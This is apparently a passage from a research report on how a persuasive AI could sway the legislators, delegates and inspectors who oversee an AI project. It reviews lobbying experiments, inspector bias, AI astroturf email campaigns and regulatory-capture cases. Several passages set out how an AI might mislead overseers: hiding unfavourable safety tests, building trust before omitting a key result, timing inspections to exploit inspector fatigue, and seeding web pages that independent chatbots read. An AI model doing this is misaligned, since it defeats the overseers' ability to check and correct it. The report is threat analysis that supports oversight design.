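Enforcement would be feasible for public facts, since Hackenburg and colleagues have shown that software can check hundreds of thousands of claims. But web search cannot confirm the project's unpublished test results, so someone would have to check the AI's statements about them against the project's own records. The organization would also have to want its AI to comply. GPT-5.2 shows that developers can build a model that resists requests to mislead, but the other models show that they do not always do so.

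A ban on false statements could even make misleading statements harder to correct. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues had a second AI rebut the false claims, and belief in the theories fell below its starting level. If every claim is true, a critic has no false claim to rebut and must work out what the AI omitted. Delegates who know that the AI cannot lie might also check its statements less carefully, though none of these experiments tested that.

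Extending the ban to misleading selection would cover the 20 tests in principle, but Farina and colleagues expect such bans to be unenforceable because selection is hard to detect. Requiring a fixed number of results would not help much. When their senders had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they already showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, but picked the best ones. A duty to state how many tests the project ran would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could check the number against the project's computer logs. In the example, that number alone would lower the delegate's confidence from 98.6% to 42% or less.

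## Field experiments and studies on legislators, officials and inspectors

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or paid volunteers, who rarely deal with professional persuaders, while legislators deal with them every working day. The few experiments on legislators and officials nearly always used human persuaders, so the results cannot show how persuasive an AI would be. They are more useful for learning whose information overseers act on.

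### Briefings from a staffer

For *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Zelizer worked with a staff member of the Veterans Caucus in an American state legislature. A caucus is an informal group of members with a shared interest, and this one included both parties. The staffer briefed 76 members of the lower house, nearly all of them face to face, on four bills each, which Zelizer had picked at random from a list of 16. Each briefing covered the problem the bill addressed, the bill's cost and the change it would make to the law, and came with a printed research report. The staffer told members that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

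Zelizer then counted how often members cosponsored a bill, which means signing it as a public supporter. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills the staffer had briefed them on and 8.1% of the others. After adjustment for differences between bills and between members, the effect was 5.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.4), an increase of about 60% over the baseline. These points measure the share of bills signed, so they are not comparable with points on an opinion scale. The effect was about the same for bills that reached the floor, which every member would have known about, so the staffer probably did more than tell members that the bills existed.

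One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error. Members the staffer had briefed on it were 16 percentage points less likely to cosponsor it than other members, and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Both estimates are shaky, because they rest on about 20 briefed members and Zelizer singled out the bill afterwards. But they suggest that members listened to the content of the briefings rather than supporting whatever the staffer brought up.

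Information about veterans' bills was unusually scarce in this legislature. None of its 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and it had no veterans committee. After an earlier joint committee on veterans closed, the share of veterans' bills that the median House member cosponsored fell from 12.5% to 4.7%. An assembly that oversees an AI project might be just as short of independent information, and briefings could then have a similar effect. Zelizer warns, however, that a one-page report would probably not change a US senator's position on a famous issue. The veterans' bills were broadly popular, and members had little to lose by cosponsoring them.

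The briefings seemed to work mainly on members who often supported the sponsor's other bills, and to have little effect on those who rarely did. This difference was statistically clear with only one of Zelizer's two measures of similarity. If it is real, a briefing would win over wavering members more easily than convinced opponents.

### The same facts from a lobbyist

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports an experiment conducted in the same legislature a year later. It assigned 29 members to the caucus staffer and 24 to a citizen advocate. Both gave the same information about the same bills. The advocate was a disabled veteran and former legislative intern who attended caucus meetings and interviewed legislators on his own public access television show. He met 22 of his 24 members in their offices.

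Members cosponsored 26.7% of the bills the staffer had discussed with them, 13.5% of those the advocate had discussed, and 16.3% of the bills in the control group. By chance, however, the staffer's briefings had included two very popular bills unusually often. Adjusting for this reduced the staffer's effect from about 10 percentage points to 4.

The other three experiments took place in a north-eastern legislature with high salaries and year-round sessions. A college's in-house lobbyist, and later the president of a trade association, sent about 200 members information on education funding and asked them to tweet their support. In the college lobbyist's two experiments, the control group also received the request to tweet, but not the research report.

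| Source of the information | Measure of support | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staffer, Zelizer's first experiment | Cosponsorship | +5.0 | 1.6 to 8.4 |
| Staffer, a year later | Cosponsorship | +4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |
| Citizen advocate | Cosponsorship | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweets | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweets | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
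| Trade association president, 2018 | Tweets | 0 | Nobody tweeted |

Repetition did not help the college lobbyist either. Of the members who received his report in both years, 1.2% supported the funding in the second year, compared with 2.4% of those who never received it. Each group had 85 members, so the difference was one tweet.

Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists and that nonpartisan staff may have more credibility. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest. In the only experiment that compared the two sources, the staffer's effect could be zero, and the gap of about 5 points between staffer and advocate could easily be due to chance. The evidence that staff can influence legislators comes mainly from Zelizer's first experiment, and the evidence that lobbyists cannot comes from four null results.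 Three of those relied on easily ignored written messages and on tweets that hardly anyone sent.

Lobbyists may also have more influence at other stages. In all four experiments the proposals were already drafted, but help with drafting is central to Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying as a subsidy. Camp and colleagues add that party leaders, constituents, journalists and lobbyists cannot all have large, independent effects on the same vote, so legislators must ignore most appeals most of the time. The project's AI would face the same competition, although it might have fewer rivals in a technical vote on a training run than in a vote on education funding.

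Legislators have good reason to discount a lobbyist's claims when they cannot check them. Theory suggests that the lobbyist should be more persuasive if they can. An AI could link each of its statements to a test record, which would answer doubts about whether the statements were true. Legislators could still suspect that the AI had picked favourable records, as in the example of the 20 safety tests.

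### Dinner with the staff

Camp and colleagues also describe two experiments by other researchers. Yan (2020) found that a phone call from an interest group's employee did not make state legislators more likely to support the group's bill. There was some evidence that calls from constituents did persuade them.

In *Social Lobbying*, Grose and colleagues (2022) had lobbyists approach legislators' staff about an education item in a state budget. This raised legislators' public support for the item by 12 percentage points, but only if the lobbyist took the staffer to dinner; lobbying in the capitol building did not work. The size of the effect is uncertain because this is a single study and Camp and colleagues quote the 12 points without a margin of error.

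The dinner result suggests that legislators do not always discount sources with a stake in the outcome. These lobbyists had a stake, but they reached the legislator through a trusted employee, in a setting that built a relationship. A text-based AI cannot take a legislator to dinner, but it could spend months helping a delegate's assistant with routine work, and it could prepare the project's human staff for the dinners they attend.

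### How a briefing spreads between offices

Legislators cannot study every bill, so they often follow a colleague who seems to know the subject. Political scientists call this cue-taking. In interviews, legislators have said it matters for 40% to 75% of their votes, but legislators may also vote alike because they have similar views or hear the same news.

Randomly assigned briefings can avoid this problem. Most members of the legislature Zelizer studied shared an office suite with one or two others. If a member became more likely to sign a bill because the staffer had briefed her suitemate about it, some influence must have passed between them. Zelizer combined the data from the two staffer experiments, which gave 2,080 legislator-bill pairs. The table shows the effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals calculated from his standard errors.

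| Bills | Member briefed | Only suitemate briefed | Both briefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.5 (0.8 to 8.2) | 3.5 (0.4 to 6.6) | 11.8 (6.1 to 17.5) |
| Failed in committee | 5.2 (0.9 to 9.5) | 0.3 (−3.4 to 4.0) | 9.5 (2.4 to 16.6) |
| Reached the floor | 3.4 (−3.1 to 9.9) | 8.6 (2.9 to 14.3) | 13.9 (4.1 to 23.7) |

A briefing moved the briefed member's suitemate almost as much as it moved the member. The effect on suitemates appeared only for bills that reached the floor. This fits Zelizer's conclusion in *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* that legislators look for cues late in the process, when they have to take a position. Briefing both members had a larger effect than the sum of the two separate effects, but the difference was barely statistically significant.

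The average combines two very different results. Zelizer's *Supplementary Materials for “Is Position-Taking Contagious?”* (2018) reports that the effect on suitemates was zero in the first experiment and 6.4 points in the second, with an interval of 0.5 to 12.3. Earlier experimental work on cue-taking had found little effect. One study, which used the random allocation of offices in the US Congress, found no important influence between neighbours. The legislators in Zelizer's experiments chose their own suitemates, who were often friends and always from the same party, so they may have influenced one another more than neighbours assigned by lot. But the experiments cannot show whether suitemates discussed the bills or merely noticed each other's signatures.

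In the supplementary materials, the citizen advocate's briefings barely moved the members he met (0.7 points) but may have moved those members' suitemates by 4.4 points. The interval for the suitemates runs from −1.5 to 10.3, so this could be noise. If the effect is real, a lobbyist's message may be more convincing when a colleague passes it on, because the listener no longer hears it from a lobbyist.

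Talk between delegates could therefore help the project as well as hinder it. In the models of private persuasion, delegates who compare their messages can expose the project, but in the legislature Zelizer studied, contact between members apparently spread support for a bill to people the staffer had not briefed.

As a rough illustration, suppose that the 53 opponents of the training run responded like Zelizer's legislators. Briefing all of them, so that every suitemate had heard the same case, would win about six votes, and the project needs three. The true figure would probably be lower, because signing a popular bill for veterans is much easier than reversing a position on a contested vote, and Zelizer's results suggest that opponents are the hardest to move.

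### Evidence that politicians do not want to hear

Even a trusted source may fail to persuade politicians if the evidence conflicts with what they already believe. According to The Living Library's *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Martin Baekgaard and colleagues studied this in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians. In one, politicians saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools and had to say which school did better. They had to work out for themselves that 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other.

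When the schools were called A and B, about three quarters of the politicians answered correctly, and their political attitudes made no difference. When one school was public and the other private, attitudes mattered. In this experiment and a similar one on road maintenance, between 84% and 98% of politicians answered correctly when the right answer suited their attitude to public services, but only 38% to 61% did when it conflicted strongly with that attitude.

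In another experiment, extra evidence mostly helped the politicians who already agreed with it. The politicians compared public and private rehabilitation centres using one, three or five sets of figures that all pointed the same way. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between politicians who liked the result and those who did not grew from 28 points with one set of figures to 50 points with five. When the public centre did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but that increase was not statistically significant.

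Ordinary Danes showed a bias of about the same size. But politicians seem more resistant than the general public to attempts to reduce such bias, according to *Motivated reasoning and policy information*.

These results suggest a limit on how far an AI can persuade by supplying large numbers of facts. A delegate who has campaigned against big technology projects for years may misread even a clear and favourable safety result. However, most delegates will have no political attitude towards a particular safety test, so they are more like the politicians who compared schools A and B. The bias also gives the project a reason to present the training run differently to each delegate, for example as a public investment to one and a boost to private industry to another. Experiments on the public found little benefit from such tailoring, but politicians with strong attitudes might respond more.

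Brazilian mayors were more open to evidence. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) asked 764 municipal officials, most of them mayors, to estimate how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. The officials could give up part of their stake in a prize draw to learn the result of a real study, and on average they gave up a share worth about $36. After seeing the result, they generally moved their estimates towards it, and moved them further if the study was large, but about a quarter did not change their estimates. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that the officials favoured results that confirmed their earlier views, although the test was not very precise.

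The contrast with Denmark is probably due in large part to the subject. Danish politicians disagree along party lines about private schools, while a forecast of children's test scores is not obviously partisan.

In a second experiment, Hjort and colleagues invited a random half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute talk about research on reminder letters to taxpayers. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities in the control group were sending such letters. Attending the talk raised that share by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so the invitation must have raised it by about 4 points. A simple comparison of groups this size has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The effect is therefore uncertain, but it was on actual policy and lasted over a year. The mayors' tax officials had also changed their beliefs, although many had presumably not heard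 the talk.

The letters were cheap and nobody had much reason to oppose them. The invitation also came from a nonpartisan confederation of thousands of municipalities, and the researchers came from well-known universities. Hjort and colleagues say that mayors might respond differently to other sources. As in Zelizer's study, officials acted on information from an organization they regarded as being on their side.

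### What inspectors write down

Most studies of inspectors are observational and compare records of past inspections, so other explanations are harder to exclude. An exception is a randomized reform of environmental auditing in Gujarat, India. The studies measure how familiarity, fatigue and money affect what inspectors report. They concern factories and restaurants rather than AI laboratories, and nobody was trying to persuade the inspectors.

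Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, examined more than 10,000 audits of factories that supply multinational companies. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations of the companies' codes of conduct. They reported 4% fewer, or about 6.2, if someone on the audit team had visited the factory before. If familiarity had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. They reported 8% fewer, or about 5.9, when the factory or its agent, rather than the buyer, paid for the audit.

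The researchers compared each factory with itself over time and allowed for the number of earlier audits, so the result does not simply reflect good factories or gradual improvement. The auditing firm also told them that it assigned auditors mainly by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader. But a returning auditor might find fewer problems because the factory has fixed the things she looks for, rather than because she has become lenient.

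*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), a study of Florida restaurant inspections, found a larger difference. New inspectors reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, after accounting for differences in how strict inspectors are. Jin and Lee think inspectors probably pay more attention the first time they see a place.

Scheduling also affects how many violations inspectors report. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, analysed thousands of food-safety inspections and found that inspectors reported fewer violations as the day went on. According to The Counter's *Oh rats! Food safety inspectors are more lenient toward restaurants*, the number fell by 3.2% with each further inspection. At that rate, an inspector would report about 12% fewer violations on the fifth inspection of the day than on the first. Inspectors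 also reported fewer violations when a visit threatened to keep them past their usual finishing time, and more when the previous site had done badly.

An AI project could use these tendencies without changing what an inspector believes about it. If it helps plan a visit, it could show her its cleanest site first and leave the most complicated one until late afternoon. It could ask for the same inspectors each year, reasonably arguing that they already know the buildings. An AI that had studied her earlier reports could also predict which rooms and records she was likely to skip. None of this requires superhuman persuasion, although a capable AI would plan the visit better than most facilities managers.

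The effects are fairly small in percentage terms, but an average count of violations is a poor guide to the chance of missing one serious problem. A restaurant inspector who overlooks a dirty shelf will probably still report the fridge that is too warm, but an inspector of an AI project may have only one opportunity to notice an undeclared data centre.

The benefits of experience could outweigh the harm from familiarity. Short and colleagues found that teams with longer-serving auditors reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Teams whose best-trained member had taken nine courses reported about one more violation per audit than teams whose best-trained member had taken two, a difference roughly three times the drop associated with a returning auditor.

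### Emails from GPT-3

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have had legislators, officials or inspectors talk with an AI that was trying to persuade them. The closest large study tested whether legislators would answer AI-written emails.

In 2020, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 American state legislators, an experiment they describe in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students had written letters for and against policies on six issues, and OpenAI's GPT-3 generated more from these examples. Legislators replied to the AI's letters only about 2 percentage points less often than to the students'. Reply rates did not clearly differ on gun control, health and education, but on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, the rate was about 4 points lower for the AI's letters.

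Some legislators noticed oddities. One letter came from a "Rebecca" who described herself as a single father, and others lacked the local details that real constituents tend to mention. GPT-3 is much weaker than today's models, which would make fewer such mistakes.

The experiment measured replies, which indicate whether the letters seemed genuine but not whether they changed anyone's position. The method would also break a rule against lying, because a letter from an invented constituent contains false statements. The project could stay within the rule by helping real supporters write their own letters. Yan's results suggest that genuine constituents may have influence that an interest group's employee lacks.

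The other possible route to legislators is through AI that helps their staff. Fu, Newman and colleagues (2023) recruited 120 people to act as staffers answering constituents' emails, and gave them AI suggestions for either single sentences or whole messages. This is close to how a legislative office might use an AI, but the participants were not real staffers. The study was about the design of writing tools and did not test whether an AI's suggestions could shift an office's position.

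### Advocate or assistant

The studies of legislators suggest that overseers discount information from sources with an obvious interest but act on information from sources they trust. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. If both claims are right, the danger from the project's AI depends heavily on whether delegates encounter it as an advocate or as staff support.

If the chatbot opens every conversation by arguing for the training run, delegates may treat it like any other lobbyist. The lobbying experiments would then suggest an effect close to zero, but that estimate could be too low because none of the lobbyists was more persuasive than champion debaters. Delegates also cannot rely on a label to put them on their guard. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that such labels did not make policy messages less persuasive to the American public.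 Politicians have far more experience of lobbyists than the public does, but it is unknown whether that would make them more sceptical of an AI.

Suppose the same AI summarises the safety report, finds the relevant page of the annex, drafts a delegate's questions and checks her arithmetic. After a year of this, it resembles the caucus staffer more than the college lobbyist. She may have stopped checking its work without ever deciding to trust it. The caucus staffer probably gained credibility by endorsing nothing and by mentioning the flaws in a badly drafted bill. An AI could likewise earn credibility by being candid on a hundred minor questions, then leave out one important test result before the vote that matters most to the project.

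The AI could also reach delegates through other people. It could help a clerk write a background note, or help one delegate explain the safety tests to a colleague who shares her office. The colleague would then hear the project's case from a friend and might have no reason to discount it. A rule requiring the chatbot to identify itself as the project's product would not cover this, because the friend may not know, or think to mention, where the explanation came from.

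A fairly simple experiment could test the distinction. Researchers could give legislators the same AI-written briefing on real bills and randomly vary whether it came from an interest group's AI or from one run by the legislature's own research service. Zelizer's design, with several bills for each member, would suit this well. The experiment would show how much of the staffer's influence an AI can gain just from being run by the legislature's research service.

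## Observed cases: AI in politics and overseers won over before AI

Political campaigns, lobbying firms and foreign governments already use AI to persuade people. The effects on voters and social media users look small so far. There is much less evidence about the effects on officials, and it is harder to interpret.

### Voters who did not reply

Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements for the US midterm elections of November 2026. Tadepalli points out that Republicans did about 90% of this spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed many minds, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about the kind of AI that was so persuasive in experiments, because Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements, and an AI that makes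 a campaign video does not answer the viewer's objections.

Campaign chatbots are a closer match. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes systems that campaigns load with approved material and that can hold thousands of text conversations a day. According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. At those rates, texting 10,000 voters would produce about 170 replies and 17 to 34 conversations of at least an hour. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that some people in the text-messaging business doubt that AI will rescue a tool voters find annoying.

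Foreign influence operations have done no better. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report covered five operations and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads. Many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The models they used were much weaker than today's, but they would not have gained an audience with a better model either.

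Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also concludes that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Linch also gives more weight to the small visible effects than to the experiments.

By contrast, Linch describes a case outside the laboratory in which AI was highly persuasive. Researchers in Zurich ran a covert experiment on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Their AI accounts changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the forum's real users. The AI lied freely, posing in one case as a rape victim and in another as a trauma counsellor, so the result cannot show how persuasive it would have been if it had been honest. But the forum's users had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to compete for their attention, and it did about as well as the laboratory results would suggest. Overseers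 resemble these users more than they resemble voters who receive an unwanted text message.

### 20,000 emails to an air-quality board

The best-documented campaign aimed at officials took place in southern California. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. Its staff spent about two years drafting rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters to encourage electric ones. They estimated that the rules would avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths.

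Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 emails against the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Most items on the board's agenda attract fewer than ten comments. On 6 June 2025 the board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5. Two of the members who voted no said this was the first time in over 25 years that the board had voted down a regulation its staff recommended.

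The Los Angeles Times uncovered CiviClick's role, and Government Technology reprinted the story as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. It is uncertain whether AI generated the comments and whether they swayed the decision. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, CiviClick's chief executive later denied that the company had used AI in this campaign, though he confirmed that it offers clients AI tools for personalizing messages. A Sierra Club adviser who supported the rules does not believe the denial.

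It is also unclear how many of the emails were genuine. Agency staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and five replied. Two confirmed writing the emails, and three knew nothing about them. Several messages had come from a single CiviClick address under different names, and one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had drafted. These are good reasons for suspicion, but five replies are too few to estimate how many of the 20,000 emails were fake. CiviClick says it contacted more than half a million people in the region, so it could have collected that many genuine messages if about one person in 25 had agreed to send one.

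Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board's vote. Matt Klink, the consultant who hired CiviClick, said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", though he had an obvious interest in taking the credit.

The emails matter much less in the board members' own accounts. In *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (Orange County Board of Supervisors, 2025), Janet Nguyen and Carlos Rodriguez, who both voted no, write that they knew at once that their constituents opposed the rules, and that they worked to rouse opposition themselves. They credit the more than 250 people who spoke out and do not mention the emails. A third member, V. Manuel Perez, cited the cost to homeowners and small businesses in a statement (Office of Supervisor V. Manuel Perez, 2025). He had noted at the meeting that no city council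 in the Coachella Valley supported the rules.

The board also faced other pressure. Klink's wider campaign counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups as opponents of the rules. McLaughlin (2025) reports in *Southern California Regulators Reject Plan to Phase Out Gas-Powered Furnaces* that the day before the vote, the federal prosecutor in Los Angeles threatened to sue if the rules passed.

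Two changed votes would have passed the rules, so even a modest influence could have been decisive. But at least two of the seven members opposed the rules from the start, and nobody has shown that the emails swayed any of the others. Officials also rarely admit to yielding to mass emails, so their silence is not strong evidence that the emails had no effect.

If the emails worked, they changed what the board believed about public opinion, not about air pollution. An AI project could try the same with an assembly. Inventing constituents would be lying, and signing real people's names without their consent would be worse. But the project could honestly find the few thousand people in each delegate's region who would gain from the training run and help each of them write a good letter.

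### Letters that reach the staff first

A similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area appears to have reached the officials who prepare decisions as well as those who vote on them. While the regional air district was considering when to enforce rules against gas water heaters, it received dozens of emails asking for more economic analysis first. In spring 2026 its staff recommended a year's delay. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI had sent at least 85 of the emails for the Bay Area Council, a business group. Staff had noted the apparent local opposition, but Green does not establish that it changed their recommendation.

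This campaign needed far fewer letters than the one in Los Angeles. A staff recommendation also shapes the board's starting point, so a few letters at that stage may achieve more than thousands on the eve of a vote.

When two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, the constituents who had supposedly sent them did not know what the commissioners were talking about. A member of a large assembly with a full inbox may not reply, and a reply would not expose a letter that a real supporter had knowingly signed.

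In March 2026, 22 state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate both Californian campaigns, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). Investigators with access to the companies' records could determine who wrote the emails, but would have more trouble establishing why the board members voted as they did.

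### Overseers who consult a chatbot

Some overseers turn to AI on their own initiative, so an AI does not always have to seek them out. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed a ChatGPT-written ordinance on stolen water meters. According to the Associated Press, the councillor who proposed it told his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it only after they had passed it. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the newspaper Dagens Industri in 2025 that he often asked chatbots for a second opinion. In September 2025, Axios reported that the US House of Representatives would offer Microsoft's Copilot assistant to as many as 6,000 of its staff.

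These examples show that elected politicians and their offices use chatbots for drafting and advice, but not how often they do so on important questions. The same politicians may also have to regulate the companies that supply the chatbots. In August 2025 Anthropic offered its Claude models to all three branches of the US government, including Congress, for one dollar. There is no evidence that any developer has used such an arrangement to influence legislation, but it puts the developer's product in the role of a staff assistant rather than a lobbyist, whose claims legislators seem to discount.

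An organization can also influence a chatbot that somebody else runs. Modern chatbots search the web before they answer questions about current events, so whoever publishes the pages they find can affect the answers. The New York Times' *US politicians are trying to change what chatbots say about them* (2026) describes a candidate for Missouri's state legislature whose opponent was a chatbot's first recommendation. After he rewrote parts of his website, the chatbot favoured him instead. A research company found that new text on Wikipedia appeared in a chatbot's answer after about 12 minutes.

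Before the 2026 midterms, websites of unknown origin posed as local news outlets and promoted Democratic candidates in important House races. Huo (2026) found in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Rivals and journalists also publish pages about a political candidate, but hardly anyone outside an AI project would write about the details of its thirteenth safety test. A delegate who avoided the project's chatbot and asked an independent one might therefore get an answer drawn almost entirely from the project's own pages, with no sign of where it came from.

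### Does the reach objection apply to overseers?

A serious objection to the argument about oversight is that persuasive skill is of little use if people can ignore the persuader. The failures with voters support this objection, since voters can delete a text message. Kalla's eight weeks of stealth persuasion also had little effect.

Overseers are in a different position because their job includes reading the organization's documents and meeting its staff. If 80 of 101 delegates open the project's chatbot, its reply rate is 79%, compared with 1.7% for the campaign.

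Overseers are also few, so an organization can prepare for each one. Many return for years, so it could observe which arguments convinced a delegate one year and use them the next. Voters rarely stay in contact with a campaign after election day, which is one reason campaign results are a poor guide to repeated persuasion.

But the same conditions also give a delegate some protection. Other people watch her decisions, and she may have to defend them to journalists and her party. She hears from experts, rival governments and campaign groups as well as from the project. She also expects the project to argue for its own plans, whereas many participants in the experiments had no particular reason to distrust the AI.

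How well these protections work varies from one body to another. Briefings from other people help only if those people know enough to disagree. Journalists can report that a delegate changed her vote, but they cannot easily tell whether a good argument or a misleading one persuaded her. Expecting advocacy helps more against a director's speech than against an answer to a technical question, which may not look like advocacy.

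AI's reach also gives it less of an advantage over people when the audience is small. Much of AI's practical advantage over human canvassers is that it can talk to thousands of people at once, but a government or a bank can send staff to every important member of an assembly or team of supervisors, and keep doing so for years. Cases from before persuasive AI therefore give some idea of what steady access can achieve, and how much of the result comes from persuasion.

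### Azerbaijan and the political prisoners report

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe consists of members of the national parliaments of the Council's member states. One of its tasks is to check whether those states respect human rights. In the years before 2013, when the Council had 47 member states, the Assembly asked the German parliamentarian Christoph Strässer to report on political prisoners in Azerbaijan.

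On 23 January 2013 the Assembly rejected Strässer's draft resolution by 125 votes to 79, with 20 abstentions. More members took part than in any earlier Assembly vote, according to *Azerbaijan debacle* by the European Stability Initiative (ESI), a Berlin think tank that had accused Azerbaijan of buying influence in the Assembly. At the same session, members adopted another resolution, supported by the head of Azerbaijan's delegation, on how well the country was meeting its obligations. This second text may have made it easier for members to vote against Strässer's without seeming indifferent to human rights.

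After years of allegations, the Assembly appointed three former judges to investigate. The Independent Investigation Body (2018) found that persuasion was only one of several kinds of influence.

**Bribery.** The investigators strongly suspected that some current and former members had engaged in corrupt activity in Azerbaijan's favour. The largest known case concerned Luca Volontè, an Italian who led the Assembly's centre-right group at the time of the vote. Italian authorities suspected him of accepting more than 2 million euros from Azerbaijani politicians in return for support, particularly over the Strässer report. According to the Assembly's response, *Follow-up to the report of the Independent Investigation Body* (De Sutter, 2018), the investigators identified three former members who had engaged in corrupt activity.

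At least 24 of the 125 opponents would have had to switch sides to pass Strässer's resolution. Three bribed members could not have produced that margin with their own votes, but they could have done so by influencing colleagues, as a group leader can. Investigators also may not have found every payment. Other members presumably voted no because of their governments' interests, party loyalty or arguments they had heard. The evidence does not show how many fell into each category.

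The investigators found that gifts did not play a prominent part in the affair, although the press called it "caviar diplomacy". Members and staff had received presents, most of them symbolic, but the investigators could not establish that anyone had given them in exchange for a particular action.

**Paid lobbying** falls between bribery and argument. Several former members of the Assembly took money to promote Azerbaijan's interests among their old colleagues, in breach of its code of conduct. They already had members' trust and knew how the committees worked. An AI could supply such people with better arguments but would have trouble replacing their friendships.

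Rapporteurs depend on the state they are investigating for access. Azerbaijan refused to let the rapporteur Strässer into the country for three years, so he wrote his report without a visit. Human Rights Watch (2013) nevertheless considered his account authoritative. Withholding access weakens a rapporteur's evidence and gives doubtful members a reason to set it aside, though it does not itself persuade anyone.

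The clearest example of persuasion by argument was a dispute over the definition of "political prisoner". Strässer used a definition that legal experts had developed for the Council of Europe in 2001 and that had since been applied to hundreds of cases. ESI's *Showdown in Strasbourg* describes how Azerbaijani members replied that the full Assembly had never formally voted on it. They concluded that no definition existed, so Strässer could not say whether Azerbaijan had any political prisoners. The dispute held up his report for quite some time, according to the Foreign Policy Centre, a British think tank.

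The argument's premise may well have been true, because the full Assembly did not vote on a definition until October 2012. But the argument was misleading because it left out that the Assembly had used the same definition for years, including in cases from Azerbaijan. It also changed the agenda, since members spent months discussing what a political prisoner was instead of who was in prison. A capable AI could search an assembly's records for every such unresolved point of procedure and draft a respectable case for settling it first.

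The investigators' main criticism of the Assembly itself was that its rules for choosing rapporteurs and members of important committees were opaque and incomplete. An outside party with a few sympathizers in these positions could influence what the Assembly heard long before a vote. The investigators found a group of people who worked in Azerbaijan's favour with some cohesion, but could not establish that a single organization directed them all.

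The observation of Azerbaijan's election in October 2013 is a closer comparison to inspection. Short-term observers from the Assembly and the European Parliament called the election free, fair and transparent, while election experts from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, who had been in the country for weeks, reported serious problems. The investigators found conflicts of interest among some of the Assembly's observers across the missions they examined, but could not conclude that there had been other improper conduct. The length of the visits may explain much of the difference, because observers who come for a few days see the polling stations but not the campaign.

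Public attention did not prevent any of this. It protects an assembly only if the members act on what is uncovered. ESI published its first detailed accusations in May 2012, eight months before the Assembly rejected Strässer's resolution. The Assembly set up its investigation only in 2017, after Italian television reported on the case against Volontè. De Sutter writes that few members were unaware of such practices, and that many may have let them continue through silence or indifference.

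Clearer rules on gifts, declarations of interest and lobbying have followed, according to a later report by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe. These rules would do more to prevent a repeat of the Volontè affair than to counter another argument about definitions.

### Bank supervisors who did not want to press

The case of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has more to do with habit and less with money. After the 2008 financial crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more about the big banks' risk-taking. Beim interviewed staff and delivered his *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* in 2009. It became widely known in 2014, when the news organization ProPublica wrote about it.

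Beim concluded that supervisors were too deferential to the banks. He did not attribute this to bribery or lavish hospitality. One supervisor told him that within three weeks of starting the job he had seen "the capture set in", meaning that colleagues had begun to see matters as the bank did. Beim left the report in draft because he thought Dudley might want changes. According to ProPublica, Dudley thanked him, and Beim heard nothing more about it.

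Supervisors deferred to the banks partly because they needed a steady flow of information from them, and some believed they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation. Supervisors had legal powers to demand documents, but such demands work best when the supervisor already knows what to ask for.

One example comes from meetings that Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded in 2011 and 2012. ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts. After a meeting about a deal that had worried the examiners, one of them was concerned that tough questions might discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future. The New York Fed dismissed Segarra in 2012 and denied her claim that this was because she had criticised Goldman.

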